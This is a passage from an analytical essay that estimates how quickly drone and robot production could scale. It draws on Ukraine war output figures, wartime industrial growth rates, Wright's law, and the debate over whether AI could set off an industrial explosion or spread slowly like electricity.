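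Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors, rather than a lack of money or effort. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Russia and Ukraine rely on. Output in those two countries also grew because the war created almost unlimited demand, governments signed large contracts, and workers could start assembling FPV drones in basements and garages. Better AI hardly appears in these accounts as a cause of higher output, so large numbers of drones are possible without it. Large numbers are also less decisive than one might expect. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans for 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, or about 17 a day for each kilometre of the front, but News Times cites an analyst who sees no decisive breakthrough from Russia's advances in using drones.

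### Eight doublings

Going from Ukraine's 2025 output of 4 million drones to 1 billion a year would require a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. That would take eight years if output doubled every year, or two years if it doubled every quarter. A billion drones a year would be about 2,300 per day for each kilometre of the Russian front.

For comparison, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) collects cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. The last two columns below show the yearly growth rates converted into doubling times.

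| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for eight doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65× | 5.4 months | 3.6 years |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47× | 5.6 months | 3.7 years |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8× | 8 months | 5.4 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91× | 13 months | 8.6 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7× | 16 months | 10 years |
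| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.32× | 30 months | 20 years |

Doubling every quarter means 16-fold growth a year, more than three times the fastest rate in the table. That fastest case, synthetic rubber, started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with huge government spending. The rate in the last row is far below those that Russian and Ukrainian officials report, and it probably understates how fast military production can grow.

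A drone maker could start from a larger base than Ukraine's. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Reaching a billion would take six doublings, or more than 16 years at the recent pace of one doubling every 33 months. If a massive surge in demand began at the end of 2027, they think 100 to 200 million a year would be achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible, and a billion would still look hard.

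### Which stages AI can speed up

Better AI could help most directly with design, but design is already fast. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or more than six a day. If a company needs 12 months to bring a new drone into mass production and spends two of them on design, instant design would make the whole process only 1.2 times as fast, by the bottleneck formula from the discussion of AI research.

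Parts are harder to speed up. Making a billion four-rotor drones a year would take 4 billion motors, 4 billion propellers and a billion cameras, which is about a seventh of the cameras the world now makes. If each drone carried a 0.1 kilowatt-hour battery, the batteries would take up about 5% of the world's battery output. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short first. Propellers are simple to make, so increasing output would require more moulds and machines but no new discoveries.

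The supply of a single material can limit production of larger drones. Russia's Shahed-type drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact, have bodies made with carbon fibre. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that leaked documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom describe a plant that could supply 28,000 more bodies a year and raise output by 78% by 2029. Better navigation software wouldn't make that increase happen sooner.

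Factories take time to build even when money is plentiful. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new one takes six to nine months in China at top speed, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. FPV makers have so far avoided much of this delay by working without purpose-built factories, but that gets harder at hundreds of millions of units. If a factory takes nine months to build and output doubles every three months, output grows eightfold during construction, so builders must always have seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If output doubles once a year, they need only about two thirds as much under construction as in operation.

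Energy and labour are smaller obstacles for small drones. Even if each one took 100 kilowatt-hours to make, producing a billion a year would use about 0.3% of the world's electricity. If one worker can assemble eight drones a day, final assembly would need about half a million people. AI could reduce that number with better robots, or train new workers faster, but parts suppliers would also need many more people.

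AI can simulate flights and find faults in software, but people still have to fly prototypes, test them against jamming and inspect finished batches. In the American programme, three companies had delivered drones that the military had not yet accepted because inspections were pending. Roblin couldn't tell whether the inspectors had found bad components or were just slow.

AI may matter more for what each drone can do than for how many a factory makes. An FPV drone normally needs a pilot, and software that steers a group of drones would remove that limit. But the other side can improve its defences too. The head of a Russian drone maker told an interviewer that if a tank can shoot down ten approaching drones, someone will design a swarm that launches 20.

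### Costs and Wright's law

People who expect very large numbers of drones or robots often point to falling costs. In 1936, the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described a regularity in aircraft manufacturing that people now call Wright's law. Each time the cumulative output of a product doubles, its unit cost falls by a fixed share. If that share is *q* and cumulative output doubles *n* times, then

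new cost = old cost × (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose a drone costs $500 after a company has made 10 million of them, and *q* is 20%. By the time the company has made a billion, cumulative output has doubled 6.6 times and the cost has fallen to about $114. Like the scaling laws for loss, this is a power law with diminishing returns, because each further 20% cut takes twice as much total production as the one before.

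The Pentagon expects something similar. It wants to increase its orders from 30,000 drones per phase to 150,000 and lower the target price from $5,000 to about $3,000. If the price reaches that level when the programme has bought 200,000 drones in total, it will have fallen by about 17% with each doubling of the total bought. This estimate relies on a target rather than measured prices, and prices can also fall because suppliers accept lower profits.

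Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output, but it doesn't predict how much anyone will produce or when. A factory that makes 1 million drones every year doubles its cumulative output after its second, fourth and eighth years, so under the law its costs keep falling even though its yearly volume never grows. The law gives the steady yearly fall in cost that Farmer and Lafond extrapolated only if output grows by a fixed percentage each year. Lower costs can also raise output, since a product that gets cheaper for other reasons will sell more. Forecasting volume therefore requires knowing how much buyers want at each price and how quickly suppliers can expand.

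### Robots that build robots

All the growth rates so far come from industries that depend on human workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence could end, and that growth would then be far faster than any wartime record suggests. In their first stage, AI directs human workers so that untrained people can do skilled work, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories run by AI build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year. Finally, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

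A second argument reaches a similar figure from economic statistics. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. It finds that physical output would double roughly every year instead of every few decades.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows what such a result requires. Suppose an economy's buildings and machines are worth *v* years of its output, and the economy spends a share *s* of its output on adding to them, beyond replacing those that wear out. The stock then grows by *s*/*v* a year, and output grows with it.

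| Value of buildings and machines | Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three years of output | 25% | 8% | 8.7 years |
| Three years of output | 100% | 33% | 2.4 years |
| One year of output | 50% | 50% | 1.7 years |
| One year of output | 100% | 100% | 1 year |

In rich countries today, labour is scarce, and buildings and machines are worth roughly three years of output. To double every year, a fully automated economy would need to get far more output from each machine and reinvest nearly everything. Some of that is plausible. Robots don't sleep, so a factory that now runs one eight-hour shift could triple its output, and an economy of robots needs no new houses. But steelworks and chip plants already run day and night, so they couldn't raise output by running longer.

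In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast interview, a physicist who has studied the same question defends yearly doubling even under heavy regulation. He argues that raw materials aren't a hard barrier and that a fast-growing economy would choose cheap, disposable infrastructure. The point about infrastructure makes sense, because if the stock doubles every year, 97% of it is less than five years old, and there is little reason to build anything to last 50 years. The point about raw materials is less reassuring for a forecast of dates, because even though there may be plenty of copper in the ground, new mines today often take more than ten years to open, and it is unclear how much of that delay AI and robots could remove.

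He responds to the idea that societies would choose slower growth by arguing that competition makes restraint unstable. If one country's industry doubled every year for five years, it would reach 32 times its original size, while a rival's industry growing at 3% a year would be 16% larger.

If the economy doubled every year and drone production only kept pace, going from 4 million drones to 1 billion would still take eight years. Drone production could grow faster by taking parts and factories from other industries, as American tank production did in the 1940s. Learning could also shorten the later doublings. If the first takes a year and each subsequent one takes 20% less time, eight doublings take just over four years. Like the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* timeline model, this pattern can't continue indefinitely.

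Robots have barely begun to build robots in this sense. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, because few could do much useful work. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. The current supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged from the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* exceed that range and come two years earlier. However, they assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots, the mechanism Davidson and Hadshar rely on. Denain and Rivière's estimates are therefore more useful for describing the starting conditions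 for an industrial explosion than for judging whether one could happen.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing a method, making useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and adapt to them. A new AI model speeds up the first stage, but the later ones depend on how fast people learn, companies reorganise and regulators gain confidence. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and notes that evaluating a model can't tell us whether a product is useful.

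Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines and retrained their workers.

Davidson and Hadshar's first stage contains a possible answer. Nobody in 1900 could hire an adviser who already knew the best layout for an electric factory, but a capable AI could design the layout and instruct each worker on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that much of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist until someone runs the factory, finds out what breaks and tries again. That takes time however capable the adviser is, and it takes longest where mistakes are dangerous.

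The drone war supports each side in part. Ukrainian and Russian forces reorganised around a new technology within a few years, so diffusion doesn't have to take decades when survival is at stake. But they drew on an industry that China had spent years building for civilian customers. When the United States tried to expand drone production without that industry, its deliveries fell behind for lack of parts, even though it had money, eager companies and working designs.

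*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is a normal technology, because effects that arrive slowly at first may still end in something unlike any earlier technology. This is a fair objection to using electricity to forecast the whole century, since electric motors never designed better motors or decided where to install them. It is a weaker objection to using electricity to forecast the next few years, when people will still do most of the building.

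Whether the slow stages stay slow depends on how completely robots can replace people in the production chain. Suppose robots make everything they need except one part, and the output of that part doubles every three years. Once spare stocks run out, robot production can't grow faster than that unless engineers redesign the robots to work without the part. Reducers might not limit production for long. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise their output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. An industrial explosion would need similar increases in the supply of every other part that ran short, and in the machines and mines needed to make them.
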